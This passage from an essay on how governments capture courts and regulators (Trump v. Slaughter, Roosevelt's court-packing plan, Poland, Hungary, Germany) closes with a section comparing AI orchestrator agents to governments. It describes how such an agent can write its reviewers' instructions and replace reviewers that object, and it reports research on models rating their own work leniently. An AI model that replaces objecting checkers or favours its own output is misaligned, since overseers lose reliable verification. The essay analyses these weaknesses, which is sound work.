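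Slaughter and Bedoya sued. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, Bedoya later left the case to look for other work. Lower courts ordered the government to reinstate Wilcox, Harris and Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) was still the law. The Supreme Court suspended the orders for Wilcox and Harris in May 2025. In September, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), it also suspended the order for Slaughter and told both sides to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

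In the United States, interim orders gave Trump the benefit of the new rule for 13 months before the Supreme Court announced it, whereas in Poland an interim order had saved the dismissed judges' jobs.

### The majority and the dissent

Writing for the majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. Most states in the 1780s had weak governors who shared power with a council, and the framers rejected that model, partly because council members can blame each other. A president needs subordinates because he cannot carry out every law personally. If he could not dismiss them, Roberts reasoned, they could use his power against his wishes, and voters would not know whom to hold responsible.

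Roberts then cited 1789 as confirmation. If dismissal belongs to the executive power, he argued, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the president's power to pardon or veto. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court, all under some 80 statutes. This is executive power, he reasoned, so the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners who use it. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

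Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, noted that the Constitution does not mention dismissal but gives Congress the power to create offices. She reasoned that Congress could attach reasonable conditions to those offices. The English Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to dismiss officials, and she found no sign that the framers meant to give a president more power than a king had.

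Sotomayor also read the 1789 debate more narrowly, arguing that the House was deciding whether the president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss officials, and that no version of the bill would have stopped Congress from limiting the causes for dismissal. She cited scholars who agree with her on this point though they otherwise favour a strong presidential removal power. Roberts replied that Madison had denied in the debate that Congress could "diminish or modify" the power. Sotomayor's argument is stronger, because members who voted for Madison's clause did not necessarily accept every reason he gave for it.

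Roberts has the stronger argument about the 1935 decision. The Court had protected FTC commissioners because, it said, they exercised no part of the executive power, and neither Slaughter nor the dissenters argued that this was true of the FTC today. Sotomayor instead defended the result, arguing that Congresses and more than a dozen presidents had relied on it when creating agencies, and that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate companies, make rules and bring enforcement actions.

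The majority's most difficult question for the other side was how far Congress could go in limiting dismissals. Slaughter conceded that the president must be able to dismiss officials with purely executive duties, such as the postmaster in *Myers*, and proposed that courts ask whether a limit on dismissal was reasonable. Roberts answered that this test would let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress had done nothing of the kind in 90 years, and that courts could still strike down a limit that kept the president from carrying out his constitutional duties. That test is workable for extreme cases but gives little guidance on those in between.

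### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Roberts wrote this opinion too. He and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities.

Cook's term runs until 2038, and the law allows the president to dismiss a governor only "for cause". In August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get better loan terms. Trump called for her resignation on social media and sent her a dismissal letter five days after the accusation became public. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111 years.

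The cases came out differently partly because the government argued them differently. It argued that for-cause protection for FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, but it did not challenge the protection for Federal Reserve governors. In the Federal Reserve case, it argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct would qualify, and that no court could keep the governor in office during the lawsuit. Roberts rejected all three arguments because each would have turned for-cause protection into at-will removal, which requires no stated reason.

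The immediate ground for the ruling was procedural. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post telling her to resign provided none of these. The Court did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, and Trump may try again to dismiss her after hearing her answer. A court would then consider how serious the conduct was, how closely it related to her work, and whether the accusation was a pretext for getting a "more congenial" governor.

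Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution let Congress protect neither central bankers nor trade commissioners from dismissal. Roberts relied on history to explain why Congress could protect central bankers but not trade commissioners. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private stockholders chose most or all of their directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would ruin the bank's credit. In Roberts's view, the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics.

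The history supports an independent central bank better than it supports this protection. A president appointed Cook and the Senate confirmed her, while stockholders chose most of the old directors. The president did appoint five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, but by Roberts's own account he could also remove them, so the closest historical equivalents of a Federal Reserve governor had no such protection.

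Kagan had raised the broader objection in May 2025, when the Court first suggested that the Federal Reserve was special. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025) quotes her view that its independence "rests on the same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of the labor and merit boards. Sotomayor added that the Federal Reserve can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the enforcement power that made the FTC executive. Kavanaugh defended the exception on more practical grounds, warning that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the economy.

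Roberts explained in *Cook* that a governor who could lose her job over any alleged misstep would know it, and that this would affect her decisions about "what to say and how to vote". An FTC commissioner would presumably feel the same pressure. The two opinions agree on how the threat of dismissal affects officials, but *Slaughter* treats an official's dependence on the president as a constitutional requirement.

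The dispute also shows how an official without protection from dismissal can threaten one who has it. *Collins* concerned Pulte's agency, so the president can dismiss him at will. Pulte's accusation may be sound, and the courts have not yet examined it. But a president who controls the investigators is more likely to find cause to dismiss an official when he wants to.

### Officials the ruling may still reach

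Much of the practical change came before June 2026, because the interim orders had already let the dismissals stand. When the Court ruled, the FTC still had only two commissioners. The Congressional Research Service wrote three days later that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Some agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, never had a written for-cause rule, but by convention presidents had not dismissed their members.

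The majority did not decide whether its ruling applies to bodies that only settle disputes, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims. Congress created both outside the ordinary judiciary, so their judges serve fixed terms rather than for life. Roberts said that these bodies raise different questions, which neither side had argued. Sotomayor welcomed this but could not see how it fitted the rest of his opinion, which treats deciding cases inside an agency as executive power. In 1958 the Court had protected members of a commission that judged war compensation claims from dismissal, but it relied on *Humphrey's Executor*.

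The labor and merit boards are harder to classify because they mostly decide cases but may have other functions. Their former members argued that the boards should count as courts. That argument may fail, because the Court's order of May 2025 said the government would probably show that both boards exercise considerable executive power.

The decision could also affect ordinary civil servants. Many of them carry out the law in some way, and the majority quoted Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president. An 1886 ruling lets Congress protect some inferior officers from dismissal, and the new opinion neither overrules nor reaffirms it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger called the opinion's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections.

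In early 2026 the government moved tens of thousands of civil service jobs into a category without the usual protection against dismissal. Employees who keep the protection generally have to appeal a dismissal to the merit board first. If the president can replace the board's members at will, he can influence those cases without changing the civil service law.

### Accountability to voters

Supporters of the ruling argue that FTC commissioners were using the president's own power, so Trump did not disable a check on his power or take anything from a rival branch by dismissing them. They also argue that the agencies themselves were unchecked. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, writes that agency officials could make policy, prosecute and judge "with no meaningful check on their power". Her organisation, the Pacific Legal Foundation,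 had filed a brief supporting the president.

The agencies were not free of politics either. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in his concurring opinion that Humphrey owed his seat largely to his loyalty to the Republican Party. Roberts argued that officials who do not depend on the president often come to depend on Congress, which controls their budgets and writes their statutes. In support, he cited an article Kagan wrote in 2001, when she was a law professor.

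At-will removal also has the advantage that a new president can replace every agency head on the first day, so nobody can fill these agencies with allies who stay on after an election defeat. In Poland, Tusk had no such power over the judges appointed under PiS. If Trump fills the FTC with loyalists, his successor can dismiss them all under the same power he used to dismiss Slaughter.

But elections are a blunt way to hold a regulator accountable. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and few will change their vote over one FTC decision. A second-term president cannot run again. For-cause protection also left the president a good deal of influence. He chose the FTC's chair and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their work, and the agency's priorities shifted noticeably from one administration to the next.

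Critics mainly argue that Congress gave these agencies so much power because the president would not control them. Sotomayor quoted a 1941 history that found nobody had proposed creating the FTC without making it independent. Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, the House cited the decision when it amended the labor board bill to include the same protection from removal. The Court has now ended that protection but left the agencies' powers in place, which gives the president control over them that Congress never voted for. Sotomayor suggested that if the FTC had gained too much executive power, the Court could have struck down some of those powers instead.

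Gorsuch voted with the majority but largely accepted this point. He thought Congress might have delegated the same powers anyway, since it has given broad authority to departments whose heads the president could always dismiss. Still, he worried about what a president could do with all the agencies at once. A company that survived an investigation by one regulator might face a new rule from another and a prosecution by a third. He proposed that the Court stop Congress from handing its lawmaking power to agencies at all, which would go much further than restoring for-cause protection.

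Congress could take the powers back itself, but the president would probably veto the bill. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to recover powers that a simple majority could give away. Tusk's coalition has a similar problem in Poland.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could require more votes for a commission's decisions, so that the president's party would need support from the other party. This would work only if the law fixed the number of votes. If a five-seat commission needed four votes and no party could hold more than three seats, one party could never act alone. But if the commission needed two-thirds of the members in office, two members of the same party could decide everything if the other three seats were empty. Even a fixed number would only stop a commission from acting, which doesn't help when its job is to restrain the executive.

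### A check inside one branch

The comparison with Venezuela, Hungary and Poland is therefore weakest for the FTC, which mostly restrains companies rather than the government. Trump has not removed any federal judges, and they can still rule against him. The Supreme Court did so in *Cook* on the day it decided *Slaughter*, and Kavanaugh, whom Trump had appointed, cast the deciding vote. Madison expected permanent tenure to let judges rule against the president who appointed them.

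The comparison is much closer for bodies that watch the executive. An inspector general investigates the president's departments, and the merit board can reverse those departments' dismissals of civil servants. When the president can dismiss these officials at will, the person they are supposed to restrain decides whether they keep their jobs. *Humphrey's Executor* made the same point about someone who holds office "only during the pleasure of another". The Court settled the question in a case about a business regulator, where the argument for presidential control is stronger, but its reasoning also applies to many of the bodies that watch the executive.

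A defender of unitary executive theory can answer that checks on the president belong in Congress and the courts. Madison's rule applied between branches, and he did not ask for rival bodies inside the executive. On this view, a president who weakens his inspectors is reorganising his own staff, and Congress can investigate him, refuse him money or impeach him.

This answer is reasonable as constitutional design, but in practice the other branches rely on officials inside the executive branch. Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to their departments, and Congress has few other ways to learn what happens inside an agency. Courts usually hear a civil servant's case only after the merit board has dealt with it. When the board could not issue decisions in 2025, some cases could not reach judges, even though the judges still had life tenure and all their powers.

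## When packing fails, and which rules protect a court

The US Supreme Court has had nine seats since 1869, and Franklin Roosevelt was the last president to seriously try to add more. During his first term, the Court struck down central parts of the New Deal, his programme of laws against the Depression, and no seat fell vacant. He won re-election by a landslide in November 1936 and sent Congress his plan to add seats in February 1937.

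Under Roosevelt's plan, the president could have appointed one more justice for each one who had served ten years and stayed on more than six months past the age of 70. Six of the nine justices were old enough, so the Court could have grown to 15. Three justices already tended to vote for Roosevelt's laws, so six more allies would have given him a majority of nine. He said he wanted a more efficient Court, but as Kosař and Šipulová recount, the justices quickly refuted his claim that they were behind with their work.

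No rule prevented Roosevelt from adding justices to the Supreme Court in 1937, because Congress could change the Court's size by ordinary law. Democrats also held about three-quarters of the Senate. Yet in June the Senate Judiciary Committee recommended rejecting his bill, and seven Democrats signed its report, according to HistoryNet. The committee objected that the bill "applies force to the judiciary," would achieve none of its stated aims and would set a dangerous precedent, according to the text in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *New Deal Legislation*.

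Congress had changed the Court's size before, so the committee needed to explain why this time was different. According to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary*, the committee answered that no earlier Congress had done so to change how the Court read the Constitution. This gave earlier Congresses too much credit, because in 1866, during its fight with President Andrew Johnson, Congress cut the number of seats, which kept him from filling any.

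By June, 59% of the public opposed the bill, according to a Gallup poll. Joseph Robinson, the majority leader, was still gathering votes for a milder version when he died on 14 July. Eight days later the Senate killed the bill by voting 70 to 20 to send it back to committee (Today in Civil Liberties History gives the date and form of the vote). Most of the 70 were Democrats.

Historians still argue about whether the threat worked anyway. In the spring of 1937 the Court began to uphold laws of the kind it had been striking down, including the National Labor Relations Act and the Social Security Act, a change remembered in the saying "a switch in time saved nine". Kosař and Šipulová treat the change in Justice Owen Roberts's votes as a typical result of political pressure. But the justices had voted privately on the first of these cases, about a state minimum wage, in December 1936, before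 Roosevelt announced his plan, so the plan cannot explain that vote. Roosevelt's landslide re-election a month earlier might. The later votes came while the bill was before Congress, so the threat is harder to rule out as a cause.

Roosevelt pressed on with his bill even though the switch had removed much of the reason for it. In May Willis Van Devanter, one of the conservative justices, announced his retirement. Congress had quietly passed a law that let justices retire on full salary, as lower-court judges already could, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society (2022). Kosař and Šipulová call an inducement to leave early a "golden parachute", and note that the only safeguard against it is the integrity of the judge who receives the offer. This law was a fairly innocent example, since it applied to every justice. Roosevelt had appointed five of the nine justices by early 1940 and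 seven by the end of 1941.

He therefore got his majority three years after proposing the plan, through ordinary vacancies. The plan had failed because senators were willing to vote against a popular president of their own party. No constitution can guarantee such senators, so it matters whether written rules help protect a court without them.

### Evidence from many countries

Researchers who compare constitutional guarantees of judicial independence with courts' actual independence often find a weak relationship, and sometimes a negative one. A country may write strong guarantees because its courts are in trouble, as Venezuela did in 1999.

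Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice, and that these worked in combination. That fits the arithmetic of replacing judges, since the powers to appoint and remove them are most effective together. Hamilton relied heavily on protected salaries, but this evidence suggests they do little.

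The effect was strongest in authoritarian states and where other institutions could check the executive. Perhaps rules matter most when a government would otherwise interfere and someone can still object. But the correlation doesn't show whether the rules led to judicial independence, because governments that already intend to leave judges alone may also be the ones that write good rules. Independence is also hard to measure, so researchers' scores for the same country can disagree.

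Studies of Latin America avoid part of that problem by recording something more definite, the year each judge left. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán (2026), in *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America*, followed 3,994 justices on the high courts of 18 countries between 1900 and 2021. In a year without constitutional reform, a justice had about a 15% chance of leaving. The chance rose to 28% when a reform weakened the court, for instance by shortening terms, but even when a reform strengthened the court, it was 21%. On a court of nine, these rates mean about 1.4, 2.5 and 1.9 departures a year, respectively.

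In their explanation, a government facing a hostile court weighs the political disadvantages of obeying it, purging it openly or reforming it. A reform that weakens the court is politically damaging. One that strengthens it is easier to win support for, but should leave the government with a more powerful opponent. If the reform also opens seats that the government can fill, however, that disadvantage disappears, and strengthening the court may be the least politically damaging way to take it over. The Dominican Republic's 1963 constitution promised to protect judges' tenure by law, but only after the National Assembly had purged the existing judges. Of 54 strengthening reforms in the data, 19 also contained measures that weakened the court.

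The count includes judges who died or whose terms ran out, so it does not measure purges alone. It also covers only constitutional reforms, although many governments change courts by ordinary law. Mexico's reform of 2024–25, which is too recent to be included, promised judges a popular mandate. It replaced nearly all federal and state judges through popular elections and restructured the highest court, as *Mexico’s Judicial Elections* (2026) describes.

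In an earlier study of more than 3,000 justices, *Los legados de la inestabilidad judicial en América Latina*, Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola (2017) found that purges lead to more purges. Between 1900 and 2010, most of the supreme court left within a single year 26 times in El Salvador and 22 times in Bolivia, but only three times in Costa Rica and never in Brazil or the United States. Some of this turnover was scheduled. Honduras had 23 such years, but until 2001 its justices served four-year terms that ended with the president's.

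Nobody has a good estimate of how often packing succeeds. Kosař and Šipulová chose the cases in their catalogue to show as many techniques and countries as possible. Any such list would also omit attempts that failed before becoming a bill.

### The national cases compared

In the table, time to control runs from a government's first step until its appointees held a majority.

| Case | Lever | Majority needed | What slowed it | Time to control | Reversed? |
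|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, 1937 | up to six new seats | simple majority in both houses | senators of the president's own party | plan failed; 3 years through vacancies | never took effect |
| Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, 2004 | 12 new seats and pressure on justices to leave | two-thirds, but the coalition used a simple majority | narrow majority in the Assembly | 7 months | no; new selection under way |
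| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010–2013 | one-party nomination and four new seats | two-thirds | few vacancies | about 3 years | partly, in 2026 |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, 2015–2017 | refused oaths and three seats already filled | simple majority and the president | a court president who gave the new judges no cases | about 16 months | disputed since October 2026 |
| Poland's Supreme Court, 2018 | retirement at 65 | simple majority and the president | EU court order | not reached this way | yes, within 5 months |
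| US Federal Trade Commission, 2025 | dismissal without cause | none in Congress | lower courts' reinstatement order | at once | no; the Supreme Court upheld it |

Of the three governments that captured a constitutional or supreme court, the one with the largest majority took the longest. Fidesz could change any rule, but it left sitting constitutional judges in place and waited for seats to open. A high voting threshold slows down only a government that respects it. The Venezuelan coalition had the weakest legal position but took only seven months, because it ignored the majority its constitution required.

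Democratic senators and the EU's Court of Justice also both acted before the government had filled the seats it was trying to open. If the seats had already been filled, undoing the change would have meant removing the people in them.

### Germany's amendment and the five rules

Germany tried to act even earlier. Its Federal Constitutional Court is among the most powerful in Europe, but many of the rules protecting it were in an ordinary statute that a simple majority in parliament could have changed. The debate drew on what Law and Justice had done in Poland, according to ConstitutionNet's *Resilience lite*. On 19 December 2024 the Bundestag, the lower house, voted by 600 to 69 to move several of the rules into the Basic Law, Germany's constitution (Brussels Signal (2024)). The Bundesrat, which represents the 16 state governments, agreed the next day.

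The Basic Law now fixes the number of judges at 16, their terms at 12 years and their maximum age at 68. It also lets the court set its own procedure, so that it can take urgent cases first. The Polish law of December 2015 was meant to make the Tribunal hear cases in the order they arrived.

**Staggered terms** spread a court's vacancies over time, so that each government fills a few. Germany's 12-year terms roughly do this, since judges join at different times. If the nine American justices had served 18-year terms, with one seat opening every two years, Roosevelt would have filled two seats by early 1937 and had less to complain about. He would also have filled only four by the end of 1941, instead of seven. The rule depends on governments filling seats on schedule, and a party that keeps winning elections will still get its majority.

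**A supermajority for electing judges** is stronger, because it makes parties agree on candidates. Germany requires two-thirds, but neither the justice ministry's draft nor the final amendment put this rule in the constitution, even though Fidesz's first move in Hungary was to abolish the need for opposition support. A two-thirds rule gives any party with just over a third of the seats a veto over candidates, and if the rule is in the constitution, the same party can also veto its repeal. Leaving the rule in ordinary law makes it possible to end a blockade by changing the rule, but a government that wants to choose judges alone can change it too.

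The danger of deadlock is real. After the election of February 2025, the parties that had traditionally shared out the court's seats no longer held two-thirds of the Bundestag between them. That July, the Bundestag called off a vote on three candidates after many Christian Democrats turned against one of them. It filled the seats in September, after she had withdrawn.

**Several appointing bodies** may all have to agree on each judge, or each may fill its own share of the seats. Germany uses the second method, with the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each electing half. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán warn that bodies with their own quotas can each appoint partisans, since nobody else vets their choices. In their data, courts with such quotas had more judges leave, other things being equal. Joint appointment avoids unvetted choices but gives each body a veto, which is how Polish presidents could keep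 lawfully elected judges waiting to be sworn in. Neither method helps much if one party controls all the bodies.

**Deadlock rules** determine what happens when lawmakers cannot agree on a new judge. In Germany, a judge whose term has ended stays on until a successor takes office, and the amendment put this rule in the constitution. The rule keeps the court working, but it gives a party that likes the departing judge a reason to block every replacement. The amendment therefore allows for the other house of parliament to elect the successor if the responsible house takes too long.

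**A court size fixed in the constitution** would have stopped Roosevelt's bill at the start, and it now stops a German government from adding seats by ordinary law. It may also lead politicians who cannot add seats to try to empty existing ones. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán propose this theory and find, consistent with it, that justices were more likely to leave courts whose size the constitution fixed. Justices with life tenure were less likely to leave, though this is partly automatic because they have no term that runs out. Since a government that cannot add seats can still try to remove judges, a fixed court size also needs protection from removal, as Melton and Ginsburg's result would suggest.

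### What a majority could still do

Suppose a party won a simple majority in the Bundestag and wanted to control the German court. It could not add seats, shorten terms or lower the age limit, but it could change the statute so that the Bundestag elected its half of the judges by simple majority. The Bundesrat could delay such a law but normally could not stop it.

The party would then fill the Bundestag's eight seats as they came free, about 2.7 in a four-year parliament. After 12 years, it would have filled at most half the court. Those judges could still block rulings against the party's laws, because the court hears its main cases in two panels of eight, with four judges from each house, and a tied panel cannot strike down a law. If the party's allies also held just over a third of the votes in the Bundesrat, they could block elections there until the deadlock rule passed the right to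 fill those seats to the Bundestag.

The amendment closes the quick routes but leaves a slow one open, which is much less useful to a government that has to face voters in the meantime. It would still have been sensible to protect the two-thirds rule too and use the deadlock rule to deal with blockades, although a seat could then go without a new judge indefinitely if the same minority could block elections in both houses.

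All five rules bind a government only while it lacks the votes to rewrite them. A party with two-thirds of both houses could elect judges on its own, and it could amend the constitution to change the number of seats, shorten terms or let one body choose all the judges.

How well these rules work therefore depends on how hard it is to win a two-thirds majority. In Hungary, Tisza needed 54% of the vote and a majority in a single chamber. Germany's electoral system gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, and an amendment also needs 46 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, where each state must cast all its votes the same way. A party would have to win about two-thirds of the vote and govern most of the states, usually without coalition partners who disagreed. The voting system and the second chamber probably protect the German court more than any constitutional provision about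 the court itself.

The Basic Law also protects the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law from amendment. Germany's Constitutional Court can enforce this clause, whereas Hungary's court accepted in 2013 that it could review only how parliament had passed an amendment. But the clause would offer little protection against a party that already had friendly judges on the court.

Delay can constrain even a very large majority. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. In Hungary, that rule would have held Fidesz back for one parliamentary term, until it won two-thirds again in 2014. A milder version lets a change pass at once but take effect slowly. Kosař and Šipulová give the example of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court, which grew from 13 judges to 33 between 2003 and 2020. They do not count this as packing, because the growth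 spanned several governments and the court's own head had to consent. Such a rule lets a government add judges to handle the workload but keeps it from gaining a majority on the court before the next election.

### Undoing a capture

Protective rules come too late for a court that one party has already filled. A new government can leave the judges in place, which keeps the court under that party's influence, or remove them, which repeats the method it condemned its predecessor for using. Hungary and Poland have both faced this choice.

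The argument for removing captured judges is mainly about incentives. If they always serve out their terms, a party that packs a court keeps the benefit for a decade after it loses power, while its more scrupulous rivals govern under hostile judges. The packing party risks nothing worse than the benefit running out, so every party that gets the chance has reason to pack. Kosař and Šipulová add that clear grounds for removal might also deter the judges, who would know they could lawfully be removed from seats they should never have accepted.

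But no neutral party decides which earlier appointments were illegitimate. Each new government decides that about its predecessor's appointments. Judges who have watched one purge will expect another, and may start ruling to please whichever party they think will win. Argentina has repeatedly enlarged and reduced its Supreme Court since the 1950s. Adam Chilton and colleagues, whose model Kosař and Šipulová cite, estimated that if American parties began adding seats in turn, the Supreme Court would have 23 justices within 50 years.

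How much weight to give this depends on why purges recur. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola suggest that coups and short-lived constitutions may keep creating opportunities for purges, so a single government gains little by holding back. Alternatively, each purge may damage the courts' standing and make the next one easier, which would give restraint lasting value. They report evidence that earlier purges encourage later ones, but the countries with the most purges also had some of the most coups and constitutions, so the two causes are hard to distinguish.

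Kosař and Šipulová try to write a test that would apply to any government, whatever its motives. It asks four questions in order:

1. **Is the country moving from dictatorship to democracy?** If so, the new government may change its courts without further conditions, for a limited time.
2. **Is judicial corruption widespread?** Then it may remove judges whom it has reasonable grounds to suspect, for example because their property far exceeds their income. In Albania, such vetting led to the dismissal of five of nine constitutional judges and the resignation of three others, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the process.
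3. **Did someone pack the court before?** A response is legitimate if it comes fairly soon and only cancels the earlier advantage.
4. **Is the court unrepresentative or inefficient?** Here the government needs support from several parties, a referendum or outside experts, because almost any government can make this complaint.

The third question matters most for restoration. In 2015 Civic Platform filled two seats on Poland's constitutional court too early. Under this test, Law and Justice could have taken back those two, but it took all five that Civic Platform had filled that year. The test is attractive because it gives the other side no grounds to retaliate. Like the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's proposal, it does not depend on how the judges have voted.

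The test works less well the more complete the capture is. Kosař and Šipulová admit that if a government has packed an entire court, the proportionate response is to pack all of it again. In Hungary, where 14 of the 15 constitutional judges had joined under Fidesz, a limit based on the size of the original wrong would have restricted very little. The test's first question is also open to dispute, since a party that defeats an elected strongman will say that it has ended a dictatorship. The test settles this with political scientists' classifications of regimes, but a country such as Hungary can be on the border between categories.

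The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes a deeper objection in *Court-Packing*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog. He thinks no one can judge a change to a court separately from the political programme it serves, and that Kosař and Šipulová's attempt to do so is the best so far but fails. He may be right about how people judge such changes. But as a rule for governments, his view offers courts little protection, because supporters of every programme will approve of the packing that helps it.

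One difficulty is that the government that removes judges usually also chooses their replacements. One way to separate the two powers is to bring in outsiders. In Ukraine, a panel of international experts led by the retired British judge Anthony Hooper screened candidates for the anti-corruption court. Kosař and Šipulová recommend using respected foreign judges for vetting in badly corrupted systems. Voters in a richer or more nationalist country might well resent outsiders, but a council chosen across party lines could do a similar job.

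If someone independent of the government fills the vacant seats, each removal takes a vote from the old majority without giving one to the new government. The government can then end its predecessor's capture of the court but cannot easily capture it in turn, which answers much of the case against removal. However, it has to change the appointment rules before it removes anyone, when it still expects to benefit from the existing ones. Tisza had the votes to do that in July 2026 but kept Fidesz's nomination rule.

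## AI agents that create and instruct their own checkers

In some AI systems, an agent has the power to appoint and remove its own checkers from the start. It decides who will check its work, writes the checker's instructions, and can start another checker if the last one objects. Developers build systems this way mostly because it is convenient.

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, run commands and edit documents. It looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. Its context is the text it can draw on at any moment, including its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. Contexts have a limited size, so developers often let one agent, the orchestrator, divide a large task among several agents.

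Suppose a user asks for a new login page. The orchestrator might start one agent to find the relevant code, another to write the page and another to review it. Each begins with a message from the orchestrator, works alone and sends back a short report. The orchestrator then accepts the work, asks for changes or gives it to another agent. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that this workflow determines which agent acts next, what evidence each worker receives and when a verdict needs checking, and that these choices can change the verdict.

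The reviewer is a checker, which in its simplest form is a model that reads some work and scores it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards checkers that are themselves agents. These can run the code they are judging or look up a factual claim, and some write their own scoring criteria or start further agents. They are more thorough than a model that only judges how plausible an answer looks, but there is more to configure. An ordinary program, such as a set of software tests, can also be a checker. It gives the same answer whoever starts it, although the orchestrator may have written the tests.

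### Who controls a reviewer in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, can start other agents, which Anthropic calls "subagents." Anthropic gives a code reviewer as one example.

A definition file sets a subagent's standing instructions, its tools and, optionally, its model. Users can write this file or ask Claude to write it. When Claude starts a subagent to review code, it adds a message describing the task. Claude can also name a model, which normally overrides the file's choice. If neither the file nor Claude names a model, a user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that started it, so the model that wrote the code also reviews it.

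Claude only partly controls the evidence a subagent sees. A new subagent starts with Claude's message and usually the project's instruction files and a summary of recent changes. It can read more if it has the tools. It does not see the earlier conversation unless it is a "fork", which inherits all of it.

The reviewer's report goes back to Claude under a header warning that nothing in it carries the user's authority. The header is a sensible precaution, because a subagent may have picked up hostile instructions from a web page, but it also makes a reviewer's refusal only advice unless something else in the system enforces it. Claude can stop the reviewer, resume it or start another. By default it can run 20 subagents at once, with no limit on the total over a session.

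| Decision | Who makes it in Claude Code | Closest lever over a court |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a reviewer | Claude, unless the user requires one | leaving a seat empty |
| Which model reviews | Claude, or else the definition, a user setting or the default | choosing the judge |
| Standing instructions | the user, an administrator, or Claude on request | setting the qualifications for a seat |
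| The task and the starting evidence | mostly Claude | choosing the court president who assigns cases |
| How many reviewers | Claude, within the limit | adding seats |
| Stopping a reviewer | Claude or the user | at-will removal |
| Starting another after a refusal | Claude | replacing a judge |
| Whether to act on the report | Claude | none; closer to refusing to publish a ruling |

The comparison between judges and AI reviewers is inexact. A government appoints a judge who already has her own views about the job, while an agent creates its reviewer and may write all of its instructions. Replacing a judge also takes months and happens in public, whereas Claude can replace a reviewer in seconds.

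Users and administrators, however, can take several of these decisions away from Claude. They can make nearly all subagents use one model, forbid particular subagents, or supply subagent definitions that override others with the same name. They can also attach programs, called hooks, that run before an action and can block it. In one optional mode, a separate classifier examines subagents' actions and reviews their reports before Claude receives them. Claude cannot approve a pending permission request on the user's behalf. But someone has to set up most of these protections beforehand, and a user who only asks for reviewed code leaves most of the choices to Claude.

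Since mid-2026 Claude has also been able to write a script that starts many agents at once. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes scripts that choose each agent's model and give each worker a second agent to check its output against a set of criteria. The user can read, edit or stop the script, but the settings determine whether Claude Code asks for approval first. According to Anthropic, if someone edits the script and reruns it, the agents before the first changed instruction keep their saved results, while the agent with that instruction and all later ones start over. Rewording one reviewer's instructions therefore discards its verdict and every later one. The script leaves a written record of this, which is harder to get when an orchestrator makes its choices one at a time.

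An orchestrator has good reasons to appoint and remove its reviewers. Reviewers crash, misread the task or object to things that don't matter, and an orchestrator that could never replace one would often get stuck. It is harder to say how much these powers weaken the checking when nobody intends them to.

### Judging the same action in a fresh context

A reviewing agent can favour its own work even though, unlike the officials Madison worried about, it has no salary or career to lose.

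In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the same action at different places in a conversation. In a fresh context, the user presented the action and asked the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" arrangement, the action appeared as something the model had just done, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" arrangement, the model acted and rated its action in a single response.

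One experiment used real software problems chosen because a weaker model had failed to solve them. The models wrote code patches and rated how likely each was to be correct. Software tests then showed which patches worked.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. Perfect ratings score 1, and random ones score 0.5.

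In the main example, GPT-5 rated its own patches. Its ratings scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it had written the patch in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it had written the patch in the same turn. This means it ranked about one pair of patches in 100 wrongly in the fresh context and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

Ratings rose mainly for faulty patches, so no pass mark can fully correct the bias. A stricter pass mark would have solved the problem if the model had added a point to every rating, because the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same.

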